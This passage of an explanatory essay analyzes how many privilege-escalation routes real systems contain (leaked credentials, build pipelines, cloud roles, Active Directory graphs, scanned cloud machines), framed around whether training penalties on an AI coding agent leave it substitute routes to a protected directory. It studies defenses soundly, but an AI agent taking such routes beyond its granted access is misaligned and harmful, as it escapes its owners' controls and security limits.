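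### Build pipelines, package registries and clusters

A build pipeline automates the steps around a build, from fetching the source code to publishing the result, and needs credentials for several of them. Anyone who can change the pipeline's instructions, or the code it runs, can influence how the pipeline uses those credentials. The coding agent in the example has to edit build code to do its job, so it may be able to make the pipeline change the protected file without sending any unusual request to AWS on its own.

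In *Keys on Doormats*, Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) report finding 119 working credentials on public websites for GitHub, where developers store code and run pipelines. Together, the credentials gave access to 9,720 collections of code, 4,270 of them private. The number each credential could reach ranged from zero to 3,496. Twenty of the credentials could change pipelines, and 20 could publish packages. One developer told the researchers that an exposed credential could only read public code, then checked and found that it had full access.

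Packages are software that other programs reuse, and builds download them from public registries. Some run code as soon as a machine installs them, so someone who can publish a new version of a popular package can run code on many other people's machines. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) analyzes data from one attack of this kind, which collected credentials from 6,943 machines. Those machines held 33,185 distinct credentials, at least 3,760 of which still worked when GitGuardian tested them. Of the machines, 59% were build runners, the computers that carry out pipelines, rather than personal workstations.

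A container cluster runs containers across many machines, usually under Kubernetes. Programs in a cluster have service accounts with their own permissions. Someone allowed to start a container can often choose its service account, much like passing a role in AWS. Hu and colleagues think their method would work for Kubernetes, Azure and Google Cloud once someone writes templates for each.

The container images from which a cluster starts its programs may also contain credentials that a developer left in by mistake. GitGuardian found 23,000 credentials inside images in registries that companies had unintentionally left open to the internet, and 15% of those credentials worked. For cloud credentials, the share that worked was 60% in images and 47% on exposed code servers.

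### How long leaked credentials keep working

GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked credentials, counted 28.65 million new ones in public GitHub code in 2025, 34% more than in 2024. This count includes credentials that nobody has confirmed to work. In January 2026, the company retested a set of credentials that it had confirmed as working in 2022, and more than 64% still worked.

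For an agent inside a company, private sources of credentials matter more than public ones. GitGuardian found at least one credential in 32.2% of the internal code repositories it monitored, compared with 5.6% of public ones. Of the leaks inside companies, 28% were entirely outside code, in places such as chat messages and support tickets, where people paste credentials while trying to fix something quickly. Datadog Security Labs' *Malicious AI skills, compromised npm packages, and 100+ intentionally vulnerable AWS environments* mentions a contractor for CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, who leaked privileged keys to three of the agency's cloud accounts.

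Demir and colleagues measured what happens after someone reports a leak. They searched the front pages of about 10 million websites for credentials to 14 services. Of roughly 2 million strings that looked like credentials, only 1,748 worked when tested, which is a good reason to be careful with counts of unconfirmed ones. The working credentials had been public for 12 months on average. They then emailed the owners. Within two weeks, the number still visible on the websites fell by half, from 1,405 to 706, but the number that still worked fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865, because many owners had deleted the credential from the page without cancelling it. After 172 days, 660 still worked, and the number visible had risen to 1,019, probably because some owners had republished credentials by accident.

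Owners leave credentials working partly because they don't know what else depends on them. GitGuardian describes credentials that teams have copied into build systems, container images and several code repositories, so cancelling a credential may stop something important. On the machines from the package attack, each working credential appeared in about eight places on average. If the colleague's password in the running example had eight copies on the build server, penalizing the agent for reading the one in the log would leave seven others.

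## Counting routes that share steps

Each of the eight copies of the colleague's password gives the coding agent a route to the protected directory, but cancelling the password closes all eight. The number of routes on a system is therefore a poor guide to how many would survive a given change, because that depends on which steps the routes share.

Security engineers study this with attack graphs, which are diagrams whose nodes are states or principals and whose arrows are steps from one to another. A route is a path along the arrows. Definitions vary, however. *Practical Fixed-Parameter Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of more than 180 attack graphs and attack trees that found over 90 definitions.

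Any count of routes depends on what each node represents. In *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*, Jha, Sheyner and Wing make each node a state of the whole network, including everything the intruder has gained so far. Such graphs grow quickly. The paper's first example has two target machines and four kinds of attack. Adding two more machines, four more kinds of attack and some further weaknesses increased the graph to 5,948 nodes and 68,364 arrows. If each node is a single account instead, the graph has no more nodes than the organization has accounts. The next two examples use accounts as nodes.

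### Two graphs with 64 routes each

Suppose three layers of four accounts each lie between the agent and the administrator's privileges. The agent can take over any account in the first layer. From any account in a layer, it can take over any account in the next, and from any account in the last layer, it can become administrator. A route uses one account from each layer, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 routes.

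If the administrator removes one account, or takes away the permissions that make it useful, the 16 routes through it close and 48 remain. Removing three accounts from the same layer leaves 16 routes, and removing one from each layer leaves 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. Because the layers are fully connected, the agent has a route as long as every layer still has an account. To close every route, the administrator has to remove all four accounts in one layer.

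Now suppose there are four layers, with four, four, one and four accounts. There are still 4 × 4 × 1 × 4 = 64 routes, but they all pass through the single account in the third layer, so removing that account closes all of them. Removing any other account leaves 48 routes. An account, machine or permission that many routes pass through is called a choke point.

Most of the 64 routes in either graph combine the same few steps in different ways. If the 4-4-4 graph had ten layers of four accounts instead of three such layers, it would have more than a million routes, but removing the four accounts in any one layer would still block them all.

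### Independent routes

Routes are independent if they share no intermediate account, machine or permission, which means that removing any one of these breaks at most one route. The 4-4-4 graph has four independent routes, each with its own account in every layer, and a fifth would have to reuse one of those accounts. The 4-4-1-4 graph has only one independent route, because every route passes through the choke point.

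These numbers match the numbers of accounts that the administrator has to remove. Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, guarantees that they always will. It states that the smallest number of intermediate nodes whose removal cuts every route equals the largest number of independent routes. The theorem assumes that no arrow leads straight from the start to the goal, since removing intermediate nodes could not cut that arrow. If four routes share no intermediate nodes, three removals must miss at least one of them. More usefully for an administrator, if there are at most four independent routes, removing some set of at most four nodes will close every route, even if there are thousands.

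*Approximating the Weighted Minimum Label s-t Cut Problem* (Zhang, 2020) uses the version of the theorem for arrows, in which the smallest number of arrows that cuts all routes equals the largest number of routes that share no arrows. The two versions can give different answers for the same graph.

| | 4-4-4 graph | 4-4-1-4 graph |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate accounts | 12 | 13 |
| Routes | 64 | 64 |
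| Fewest accounts to remove | 4 | 1 |
| Fewest arrows to remove | 4 | 4 |

Four routes can pass through the choke point without sharing an arrow, because it has four arrows in and four out. An administrator can block every route with one change by disabling the account, but needs four changes if permissions can only be revoked one at a time, as in the graph with no choke point. Whether the changes remove accounts or permissions, software can quickly find the smallest set that blocks every route, even on large graphs.

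### When one penalty acts on many arrows

A penalty on a step type, such as using a found credential, applies wherever that step occurs in the graph. One can represent this by labeling each arrow with its step type and deleting every arrow whose type is penalized. This assumes the best case for the penalty, in which the scoring procedure detects every penalized step and the agent always avoids such steps.

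Under this assumption, a penalty list can be shorter or longer than the smallest cut. If all four arrows into the first layer of the 4-4-4 graph are uses of found credentials, one entry covers all 64 routes, although an administrator would have to remove four accounts to block them. If the four arrows into the choke point of the 4-4-1-4 graph are of four different types, and the arrows in each of the other layers are too, one entry may not cover every route, even though removing one account would block them all.

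The choice of entries matters as much as their number. Suppose the agent has four routes, each with two steps:

| Route | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a: use a found credential | b: edit a scheduled script |
| 2 | a: use a found credential | c: start a container |
| 3 | d: change a build pipeline | c: start a container |
| 4 | d: change a build pipeline | e: assume a cloud role |

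Penalizing a single step type isn't enough, because routes 1 and 4 have no step type in common. Of the ten possible pairs, only a and d covers all four routes. Penalizing b and e, for example, leaves routes 2 and 3 as substitutes.

### Why the smallest list is hard to find

Jha and colleagues call a set of attacks critical if the intruder cannot reach the goal without using at least one of them. If L(r) is the set of step types on route r, a set C is critical when

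L(r) ∩ C ≠ ∅ for every route r

A proposed list is easy to check. Software deletes every arrow whose type is on the list and tests whether the goal is still reachable, in time proportional to the size of the graph. In the small network of their first example, the intruder needed three of the four kinds of attack, so removing any one of those three would have stopped the intruder. Without the fourth, the intruder could still have reached the goal, but not undetected.

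Finding the smallest critical set is much harder. Jha and colleagues prove that it is NP-complete. No known method solves every large case of an NP-complete problem in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Listing all the routes first doesn't help much, because even a small graph can contain an enormous number of sets of step types. If a graph has 20 stages and the intruder can use or skip a different attack at each, it has 2²⁰ sets, or more than a million.

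They therefore suggest a greedy method, which repeatedly adds the step type that occurs in the most sets not yet covered. In the four-route example, a, c and d each occur in two routes, so the method might start with c. Routes 1 and 4 would then need one entry each, making a list of three entries, while the shortest possible list has two. Jha and colleagues prove that the greedy list is at most 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/d times as long as the shortest one, where d is the largest number of sets that contain the same step type. Here d is 2, so the limit is 1.5 × 2 = 3 entries, which is the length of the list that starts with c.

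Computer scientists have since studied the problem in its own right, and *Solving the minimum labeling global cut problem by mathematical programming* (2019) credits Jha and colleagues with proposing it. Zhang studies a version in which each label has a weight. In a penalty list, an entry's weight could be the amount of honest work it would discourage. Zhang's method is fast, but it guarantees only that the total weight is within a factor proportional to n^(2/3) of the minimum, where n is the number of nodes. For 1,000 nodes, n^(2/3) is 100, so the guarantee is weak.

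These are worst cases, and real systems may be easier. Zhang cites a result that the problem becomes manageable when the list and all the routes are short. At least one step of every route has to be on the list, so software can take a route that isn't covered yet and try adding each of its steps in turn. If no route has more than four steps and the list may have five entries, the software has to try at most 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations.

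At an intermediate stage, Zhang also allows for labels that no solution may use. If every step on some route has such a label, the method returns failure, because no permitted list can cover that route. Developers face the same problem when a route consists entirely of step types that the agent needs for its job.

### Counting the unknown flaws an attacker needs

An attack graph contains only the steps that its makers know about. In *k-Zero Day Safety*, Wang, Jajodia and colleagues (2014) propose a way to take account of the rest. A zero-day flaw is one that defenders don't yet know about and so cannot fix. Nobody can say which programs contain one, so Wang and colleagues assume the worst, that any network service might. They then count how many different zero-day flaws an attacker would need:

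k = the smallest value of u(r) over all routes r

where u(r) is the number of distinct unknown flaws that route r requires. A higher k means a safer system, since it is less likely that one attacker has several suitable flaws at the same time.

In their example, an outside attacker wants to control an inner machine behind a firewall. The attacker can reach another machine, which runs a web service and a remote login service, and the inner machine runs the same login software. The first route requires a flaw in the web service and a flaw in the login software. The second requires a flaw in the firewall and a flaw in the login software. The third requires only a flaw in the login software, which the attacker uses on both machines, so k is 1.

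Suppose the administrator now lets only approved addresses use the login service on the outer machine. An attacker who wants to use the login flaw twice must also get past this restriction, which takes a second flaw, so k rises to 2. Both settings leave three ways in, and a scanner that looks for known flaws would find nothing wrong with either. Earlier measures included the length of the shortest route, the average route length and the number of routes. The number of routes would not have distinguished these two settings.

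Like the smallest penalty list, the exact value of k is NP-hard to compute. But checking whether k exceeds a small fixed number is feasible, and that may be all an administrator wants to know. Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues object in *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the calculation also assumes a complete attack graph.

For an agent that already has an account inside the system, k is often 0, because most of the routes through careless sudo rules, cloud roles and leaked passwords need no unknown flaw. k also describes only the easiest route. A network with one route that needs a single flaw has the same k as a network with a hundred such routes, each needing a different flaw, although only the second has substitutes if a route is closed.

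### Blocking arrows in Active Directory

Organizations use Active Directory, a Windows system, to manage their accounts, computers and groups. In its attack graphs, an arrow from one of these to another means that someone who controls the first can gain control of the second, through existing access or a known weakness. The goal is usually the domain administrator, the most powerful account. Administrators and intruders both use software to draw these graphs and find the shortest route, and the most prominent tool is BloodHound.

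Guo and colleagues treat the defense as a game. The defender moves first and blocks a limited number of arrows, for instance by revoking permissions. The attacker sees which arrows are blocked and takes the shortest remaining route, much as Yudkowsky expected an AI to turn to the best substitute when its preferred option was penalized. In their 2021 version, each step fails 5% of the time, so a three-step route succeeds with probability 0.95³, or about 0.86. The attacker starts from a random account, and the defender tries to minimize the attacker's average chance of success.

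They use a small example to show why substitutes make this difficult. Three starting accounts all lead to the same middle account. From there, two permissions lead separately to the administrator, and the defender can block two arrows. Blocking both permissions stops the attacker, but blocking only one achieves nothing because the attacker uses the other. A greedy defender, who always blocks the arrow that helps most at that moment, therefore cuts off two of the three starting accounts instead, and the attacker still succeeds about 29% of the time. Developers who test penalties one at a time could likewise drop two that would have worked together.

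Guo and colleagues tested this on a computer-generated directory with 5,997 nodes, only 339 of which could reach the administrator. In a version without loops, the greedy method found the best ten arrows to block in all ten trials. After they duplicated some accounts to create substitutes, it found the best answer in only six trials, and the attacker's average success against it was 0.566, compared with 0.465 against the best defense.

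*Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs* (Guo, Ward and colleagues, 2022) studies a later game in which the attacker chooses the starting account and steps have different failure rates. Finding the best arrows to block is NP-hard even if all routes are short. The problem is easier on these graphs because they resemble trees. Directories tend to follow the organization chart, with some exceptions, such as a personnel officer who needs a file from marketing.

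One of their algorithms divides the graph into small overlapping groups of nodes and works through them in order, recording only how many blocks it has used and how easily an attacker can move between the nodes of the current group. It is guaranteed to find the best answer but scales badly. Another uses reinforcement learning to make the same decisions one arrow at a time. It has no such guarantee, but it matched the best answer in 19 of 20 trials.

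The fastest algorithm takes advantage of most accounts in these graphs having only one useful arrow out. A chain of such accounts offers no choices, so one block anywhere is enough to close it, and the algorithm can treat the chain as a single arrow. With five blocks on the largest graph, it took 0.06 seconds on average, while the algorithm that works through groups took more than four hours.

The table gives the attacker's average chance of success on three generated graphs. Under "randomized", the defender blocks arrows with chosen probabilities, and the attacker knows the probabilities but not which arrows were blocked.

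| Nodes | Arrows blocked | Greedy | Best fixed choice | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,015 | 5 | 0.448 | 0.409 | 0.300 |
| 3,015 | 10 | 0.448 | 0.315 | 0.190 |
| 5,997 | 5 | 0.521 | 0.480 | 0.335 |
| 5,997 | 10 | 0.499 | 0.263 | 0.266 |
| 12,001 | 5 | 0.376 | 0.373 | 0.179 |
| 12,001 | 10 | 0.376 | 0.117 | 0.023 |

On two of the graphs, five extra blocks didn't help the greedy defender, presumably because no single block would have made a difference. On the largest graph, which has 45,780 arrows, blocking the best fixed choice of ten arrows cut the attacker's chance of success to 0.117. Routes that stayed open there under the greedy defense succeeded more than a third of the time, so these ten blocks probably cut every route in most of the trials. These results depend on failure rates that Guo and colleagues chose, and on their assumption that arrows far from the administrator are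 easier to block.

Their attacker also has a complete map, which a coding agent normally lacks. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Environment to Minimize Learner's Achievable Reward* (2023) instead uses an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. According to *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (Ngo, 2026), the attacker in this line of work tries another arrow when one fails, and the defender searches for blocks that leave the attacker the smallest chance of success.

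Ngo also reports the smallest number of arrows that must be removed to cut every route from the least privileged accounts to the most privileged ones. Of nine generated graphs with up to 10,070 nodes, eight required removing three arrows and the other required four. The directory of a real organization, with 125,444 nodes and 1,195,432 arrows, required eight. That last figure is uncertain because Ngo had to guess which accounts were privileged, partly from their names. Still, it fits the 4-4-1-4 graph better than the 4-4-4 graph, in that a great many routes can depend on very few permissions.

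Administrators may be unable to remove those eight, since people need some permissions to do their work. Ngo therefore designed a program that shows an administrator one route at a time and lets them choose which of its arrows to remove. In tests with simulated administrators and a limit of 30 rounds, the best methods took about 18.5 rounds on average for the real directory, more than twice the minimum.

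Commercial tools often rank individual arrows instead. Ngo describes a score from BloodHound's makers that counts how many nodes can reach the privileged accounts through a given arrow. In the example with the middle account, both of its permissions would get the same high score. An administrator following the ranking would look in the right place, but removing only one of the two permissions would achieve nothing.

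### Which count answers which question

On the build server, the agent can reach the protected directory through the archiver, the cleanup script, a container, or any of the eight copies of the colleague's password. The first three all work because something runs as root. No administrator can remove root from a Linux machine, so root counts here as part of the goal rather than as an intermediate account.

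| Question | What to count | Build server |
|---|---|---|
| How many ways could the agent go? | Routes | 11 |
| How many separate things must the administrator fix? | Independent routes | 4 |
| How many step types must a penalty list contain? | Smallest critical set | 4 |
| How many unknown flaws does the agent need? | k | 0 |

Developers can check whether a penalty leaves a substitute without these counts, by deleting the arrows it covers and seeing whether the directory is still reachable. For example, a penalty for using found credentials covers eight of the eleven routes and leaves three. The total number of routes matters more for estimating how likely an agent is to find one, but the eight copies are not eight separate discoveries if they are all in the same folder.

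The count of four step types also assumes that developers are free to penalize any of them. If they exempt the three that the agent's job requires, even penalizing all the others would miss at least one route. The administrator could still close all eleven routes with four changes.

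## How many routes real systems contain

The build server with its eleven routes is an invented example. Whether a penalty usually leaves a substitute route depends on how many routes real machines, cloud accounts and networks have. Researchers have measured this mostly by writing software that searches for routes. Such software can find only the types of step its makers described to it. It can also stop too early, so a search that finds nothing does not prove a machine has no routes.

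### Turning a machine into a planning problem

ChainReactor, the program that found a route through an editable backup script, relies on AI planning, an older branch of AI in which software looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. De Pasquale and colleagues have it write the facts it collects about a machine, including known flaws, in a standard planning language. A state s is the set of facts that currently hold. Each action a has preconditions, pre(a), and effects, eff(a). The planner can use the action when

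pre(a) ⊆ s

and, leaving aside effects that remove facts, the next state is

s′ = s ∪ eff(a)

On the build server, one action could be to gain privileges through a scheduled job. Its preconditions are that the agent's account can change a file and that root regularly runs that file. Its effect is that the agent has root's privileges, and the goal is any state in which that is true. For the practice machine with the backup script, De Pasquale and colleagues print a six-line plan. Three of the lines only derive, from the file permissions, what the web server's account may run or change.

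Many planners first write out every action for every combination of objects, such as accounts and files. On a machine with a thousand objects, an action that involves three of them has a billion combinations. ChainReactor uses a planner that fills in objects only as it needs them, which makes it practical to analyze a whole machine.

De Pasquale and colleagues ran it on 504 machines rented from Amazon and 177 from DigitalOcean, another cloud provider. It found previously unreported chains, their word for routes of several steps, on 16 of the Amazon machines and 4 of the DigitalOcean ones, or about 3% of the 681 machines. They later published the data behind these results for all but seven Amazon machines, whose files they could no longer retrieve.

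The 3% figure leaves out several kinds of route. The program examines one Unix machine at a time, so it can't find a route that passes through a second machine or through cloud permissions. It includes known flaws but not undiscovered ones. According to an automated summary of the paper by De Pasquale and colleagues, the program also didn't cover Linux capabilities or network drives.

ChainReactor also does not list every chain on a machine. It stops at the first one unless someone edits the facts and runs it again. The result is therefore a count of machines with at least one new chain, and it does not show how many substitutes those 20 machines had.

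### A search that continues after the first route

*Automated Post-Exploitation Attack Chain Exploration* (Ying, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes APEX, a program that searches for more than one attack chain. It uses a planner only to list the actions available at each point. Monte Carlo tree search then chooses among them by trying random continuations and returning more often to the branches that score well. A chain scores 100 points for reaching the goal, up to 10 for being short and up to 5 for using actions that other chains don't. The search considers only actions that suit the current phase of the attack, which cuts the average number of options from 952 to 219.

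Ying and colleagues started 291 cloud machines in their default configurations and changed nothing on them.

| Program | Provider | Machines | Machines with a chain | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChainReactor | Amazon | 504 | 16 | 3.2% |
| ChainReactor | DigitalOcean | 177 | 4 | 2.3% |
| APEX | Amazon | 175 | 19 | 10.9% |
| APEX | Alibaba Cloud | 116 | 8 | 6.9% |

The rows are not directly comparable, because the machines differ and the ChainReactor rows count only new chains. Ying and colleagues therefore ran both programs on the same 50 machines. ChainReactor found one chain on each of two machines. APEX found 14 chains on six machines, including those two. If that threefold difference in machines held more widely, ChainReactor's 3% would become about 9%, which is also APEX's overall share. But six machines are a small basis for such a correction. The comparison may also be unfair to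 ChainReactor, because every search was limited to 30 minutes and ChainReactor's own reported average was 37 minutes, including the time to collect facts.

APEX found no chains on 264 of the 291 machines, but it found an average of 2.1 distinct chains on the other 27. On five practice machines deliberately built to contain routes, it found 12 chains, and only one of the five had a single chain. So a randomly chosen new machine probably has no route of the kinds that APEX covers, but if an agent has already found one route, there is a good chance that the machine has another that could substitute for it. The second case is the relevant one for training, because training penalizes an agent only after it has used a route.

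Distinct chains are not necessarily independent routes. Ying and colleagues mention that correcting one editable service file can break several chains at once. On one Amazon machine, the ordinary account belonged to the Docker group, which could edit a service file that root used at startup. APEX reported a chain that used both the group membership and the editable file. Membership of the Docker group is already close to having root, so the machine probably also had a shorter route. Removing the account from the group would have closed both routes.

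Some of the reported chains may not work, because APEX does not carry them out. Ying and colleagues checked all 12 chains on the practice machines by hand, but do not say they checked every chain on the cloud machines. APEX also misses some chains. It solved 28 of 30 artificial problems that each had at least one route, but only 60% of the largest problems, which had 3,000 objects. It also leaves out kernel flaws and assumes that the intruder starts without anyone else's credentials, so its results would not have included the copies of the colleague's password on the build server.

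APEX excludes containers too, because they are isolated and often short-lived. *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images* (2026) covers about 52,900 container images from Docker's public library, but it counts flagged weaknesses rather than routes to higher privileges. A scanner flagged at least one misconfiguration in 98.0% of the images, but one of the most frequent was a missing health check, which gives no extra privileges. Another scanner flagged 4.9 million embedded secrets across 76.9% of the images. Only about 0.3% of these secrets, or roughly 15,000, were plausible credentials, and a minority of images probably contain most of them. Almost every image can therefore have a flagged weakness even if few contain a route to higher privileges.

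### Company cloud accounts

*CloudLens* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2024) applied planning to the AWS configurations of 14 companies. The configurations had between 29 and 1,648 users, and one had more than 12 million permissions. The program searched for ways that an intruder who controlled an ordinary user's account could carry out six types of attack, including deleting resources, copying sensitive data to a public place, encrypting data for ransom, and privilege escalation.

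The program found 507 users without administrator rights whose accounts would be enough for at least one attack, about 6% of the 8,231 users in the 14 configurations. But only three of the 14 companies were open to privilege escalation. Most of the plans had two or three actions, including the one that selects the user, which suggests that many of these users already had the dangerous permissions. A user who is allowed to delete a storage area doesn't need to escalate first. An AI agent in that position would have too many permissions to begin with, and a penalty on gaining more would not address that.

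Three in 14 is probably too low. Kazdagli and colleagues left out several AWS services, including CloudFormation, to keep the problems small enough to solve. On a public set of 31 test cases, their program found all 19 that involved the services it covered but could not detect the other 12. They also had to divide several configurations into parts because of their size, and they expect a faster planner to find more attacks.

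They count exposed users because counting routes proved difficult. When they tried a planner that produces several different plans, it padded the same core route with harmless actions, such as listing the files in a directory, and each padded version was formally a new plan. Any tool that counts routes needs a rule for when two routes are the same, and the count depends heavily on that rule.

Hu and colleagues' results do not indicate how common routes are, because every configuration they tested had at least one known case.

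*Permissions on the Loose* (2026) covers a larger sample, but of single applications instead of whole accounts. It examines 789 real serverless applications and reports that 47.7% have permissions they don't need. In 18.8%, or about 148 applications, the unneeded permissions include some that allow privilege escalation. Like the permission to replace a function's code, these create a route only if the account contains something more powerful to take over. The 18.8% figure also omits dangerous permissions that an application does need, which would remain after the unneeded ones were removed.

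Ngo's figure of eight permissions for a real organization's directory comes closer to counting independent routes. By the arrow version of Menger's theorem, the directory had eight routes with no permission in common. These routes could start from different accounts, so someone who controlled only one account may have had fewer. Someone who could start from any of the least privileged accounts would still have had the other seven routes after losing a permission on one.

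### Networks built for testing

Routes that pass through several machines can differ at any step, which multiplies the number of possible routes. In *ALFA-Chains*, Tulla, Vignali and colleagues (2025) used a program to find chains that combine flaws that let an intruder into another machine with flaws that raise the intruder's privileges on a machine already entered. They built a network with a web server and a database server behind a firewall, and planted three flaws that formed one chain from the internet to root on the database server. The program found that chain and 12 others. One of the 12 differed from the planted chain only in its last step, which used a different kernel flaw to gain root privileges. They carried out both of these chains successfully.

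This example illustrates a near substitute well, but it doesn't show what typical networks are like, because Tulla and colleagues chose old software with known flaws. The extra chains came from 17 other published exploits that happened to fit the same versions. Updating the software would have removed many of these chains at once.

The totals also depend on which exploits the program can use. On a network of 20 machines, it found 205 chains to all targets with one public collection of exploits and 102 with another. It found 13 chains to one target in that network, and it still found 13 in a 200-machine version made by copying the existing machines. The copies should offer more routes, so the program may have counted similar chains as one or not listed all of them.

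In a further test, Tulla and colleagues assumed that every exploit that would have given high privileges gave only low ones, as if administrators had applied least privilege to each service. The number of chains to the target fell from 13 to 7 in the networks of 20 and 200 machines, and from 13 to 11 in the small one.

### New images and systems in use

ChainReactor and APEX examined machines that nobody had used. Each new machine starts as a copy of an image, a ready-made system that a cloud provider or software company prepares. A new machine usually has one purpose and few accounts. Many customers run the same image, so someone may already have noticed its obvious mistakes.

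Every route on the build server, from the archiver rule to the password in the log, came from something people did after installing the server, so a scan on the first day would have found none of them. Kazdagli and colleagues describe the same process in cloud accounts, where permissions move away from least privilege as an organization changes. People notice a missing permission at once because something stops working, but an unnecessary permission causes no trouble that would lead anyone to remove it.

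Larger systems, like older ones, are more likely to contain a route. If each machine independently had a 3% chance of containing one, a company with 50 machines would have a 1 − 0.97^50, or 78%, chance that at least one did. Real machines are not independent, because companies often start many from the same image, and those copies all have the same routes until people start changing them.

Routes can also disappear as a system ages, because administrators install updates, close old accounts and sometimes pay for security tests. A carefully maintained old server may therefore have fewer routes than a neglected new one. But the 3% and 9% from fresh machines are poor estimates for a server that a company's staff have worked on for years. The evidence from systems in use is thinner but points to higher figures. Three of 14 companies had at least one route, even though the search covered only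 some AWS services, and GitGuardian found credentials in nearly a third of the internal code repositories it monitored.

### Are undiscovered flaws sparse or dense?

All of these searches leave out flaws that nobody has found. In 2014, the security writer Bruce Schneier asked whether vulnerabilities in software are sparse or dense. Geer (2015) explains in *The Undiscovered* that fixing one flaw is a real improvement if a program has six, but makes no detectable difference if it has six thousand. Likewise, if kernel flaws are sparse, fixing the one an agent used may leave it no other kernel flaw to use.

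Eric Rescorla had looked for an answer in data ten years earlier. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, reasons that if a given release of a program has a limited number of flaws, people should find them more and more slowly as the supply runs down. A standard model of this is

rate(t) = N · b · e^(−bt)

where N is the total number of flaws, b describes how quickly people find them, and t is the time since release. If the rate never falls, the model gives no finite total. Rescorla's data could not exclude a constant rate over long periods. That is weaker than evidence that the rate is constant, since sparse records can fail to show a slow decline. A study of all bugs in the Linux and BSD kernels, not only those that affect security, had found a decline, with an average bug lifetime of 1.8 years. Rescorla found a much slower decline for two older systems, Windows NT 4.0 and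 Solaris 2.5.1.

Rescorla also considers how likely two people are to find the same flaw. If all flaws are equally hard to find, the chance that someone rediscovers a particular one is at most the number found during the program's life divided by the number that exist. If people find 50 of 1,000, the chance is at most 5%. Fixing a flaw then does little to stop later searchers, who would probably have found a different one. If people find 50 of 60, the flaw that the next searcher would have found has quite likely been fixed already.

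On the blog Errata Security, Robert Graham argues that flaws are sparse within a program, so researchers can make a heavily studied one such as the Chrome browser much safer by finding and fixing them. He says the world's total supply of flaws barely changes, though, because people write new code faster than anyone can examine it. A reader objected that flaws can be dense even in one body of code, and cited an Air Force scan of three million lines that reported a critical vulnerability for every 70 lines, or about 43,000 in total. But the scan of container images shows that automated detections can far exceed real problems, so this figure is weak evidence until someone confirms it.

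Graham's distinction is helpful for a single company server. Its kernel is among the most closely studied programs in the world, while perhaps only two or three people have ever read the company's own scripts. Fixing a flaw in one of those scripts could matter a great deal to the company but not to anyone else.

Schneier and Geer have both given cautiously hopeful answers. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) quotes Schneier as saying that flaws are plentiful but unevenly distributed, so removing the easy ones helps a lot. Geer thought flaws were scarce enough that a plan to buy up the world's supply would work.

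Spring disagrees with both and argues that any modern software in use always has more undiscovered flaws. The argument starts from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that the halting problem is unsolvable, meaning that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every nontrivial question about what programs do, including whether a program can ever violate a security policy. No general method can therefore produce a complete list of flaws. Spring argues that this limit applies even though real computers are finite, because a program connected to a network or a keyboard can receive unlimited input. Even an isolated machine has far too many possible states to check.

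But the theorem is about programs in general and does not imply that every program has another flaw. People can prove specific properties of specific programs, especially if they write the proof and the program together, and Spring accepts that tools for such proofs work within their limits. The definition of a vulnerability may be the stronger part of the case. It covers anything that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy, including settings and unexpected interactions between systems. Policies change and differ between organizations, so a new rule can turn harmless behavior into a flaw without any change to the code. Spring concludes that organizations should focus on distributing fixes quickly and building systems that withstand failures, while still trying to write better code.

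AI tools now do some of the searching. An AI tool found GhostLock and a person found "Bad Epoll", both serious flaws in heavily studied code that earlier searches had missed. These discoveries don't show whether AI is reducing the number of flaws left to find, because search effort has also grown, and more effort can turn up more flaws even as fewer remain.

Separating the two would require searching the same code repeatedly with the same effort. Geer describes how biologists use a version of this method to count frogs in a pond. They catch and remove 78 frogs, then catch 57 in a second hunt of equal length. If each hunt catches the same fraction of the frogs present, that fraction is 1 − 57/78, or about 27%, so the pond had about 290 frogs at the start. A second catch of 78 would have given no sign that the frogs were running out. In software, fixing a flaw corresponds to removing a frog.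 The method fails if developers add new flaws between searches, as they do in any program that is still growing.

### Estimating the number of routes from two searches

A related method, capture-recapture, doesn't require removing anything. Biologists catch some frogs, mark them and put them back, then catch a second group and count how many have marks. For routes, two teams or two agents could search the same server separately and compare their lists. If the first search finds n₁ routes, the second finds n₂, and m routes are on both lists, the estimated total is

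N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the searches find 20 and 25 routes, with 5 in common. One fifth of the second list was already on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of all the routes, the first search found one fifth of them, so the total is 20 × 25 / 5 = 100. This formula tends to give too high a figure for small samples, and Geer recommends a corrected version:

N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

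This gives an estimated total of 21 × 26 / 6 − 1 = 90 routes. The two searches found 40 different routes between them, so about 50 would remain undiscovered.

The method assumes that the server does not change between the searches, that neither search influences the other, and that every route is equally easy to find. The last assumption is almost certainly false for computer systems, because a password in a log takes much less skill to find than a chain through three cloud roles. The following example has the same search results as before, but some routes are harder to find than others.

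| | Routes that exist | First search | Second search | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 10 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| Hard | 255 | 15 | 17 | 1 |
| Total | 265 | 20 | 25 | 5 |

The estimate is still 100, but the server actually has 265 routes. Fewer than 4% of them are easy, but these account for four of the five matches because both searches tend to find them. Those matches make it look as if the searches have covered much more of the server than they have. Whenever the same routes are easy for both searchers, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low.

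Geer passes on a remedy from the software engineers Vander Wiel and Votta, which is to sort the finds into groups of similar difficulty and estimate each group separately. Here that gives 5 × 8 / 4 = 10 easy routes and 15 × 17 / 1 = 255 hard ones, which is exactly right. In practice nobody knows the difficulties in advance, and the estimate for the hard routes is fragile because it relies on one match. Two matches would have halved it.

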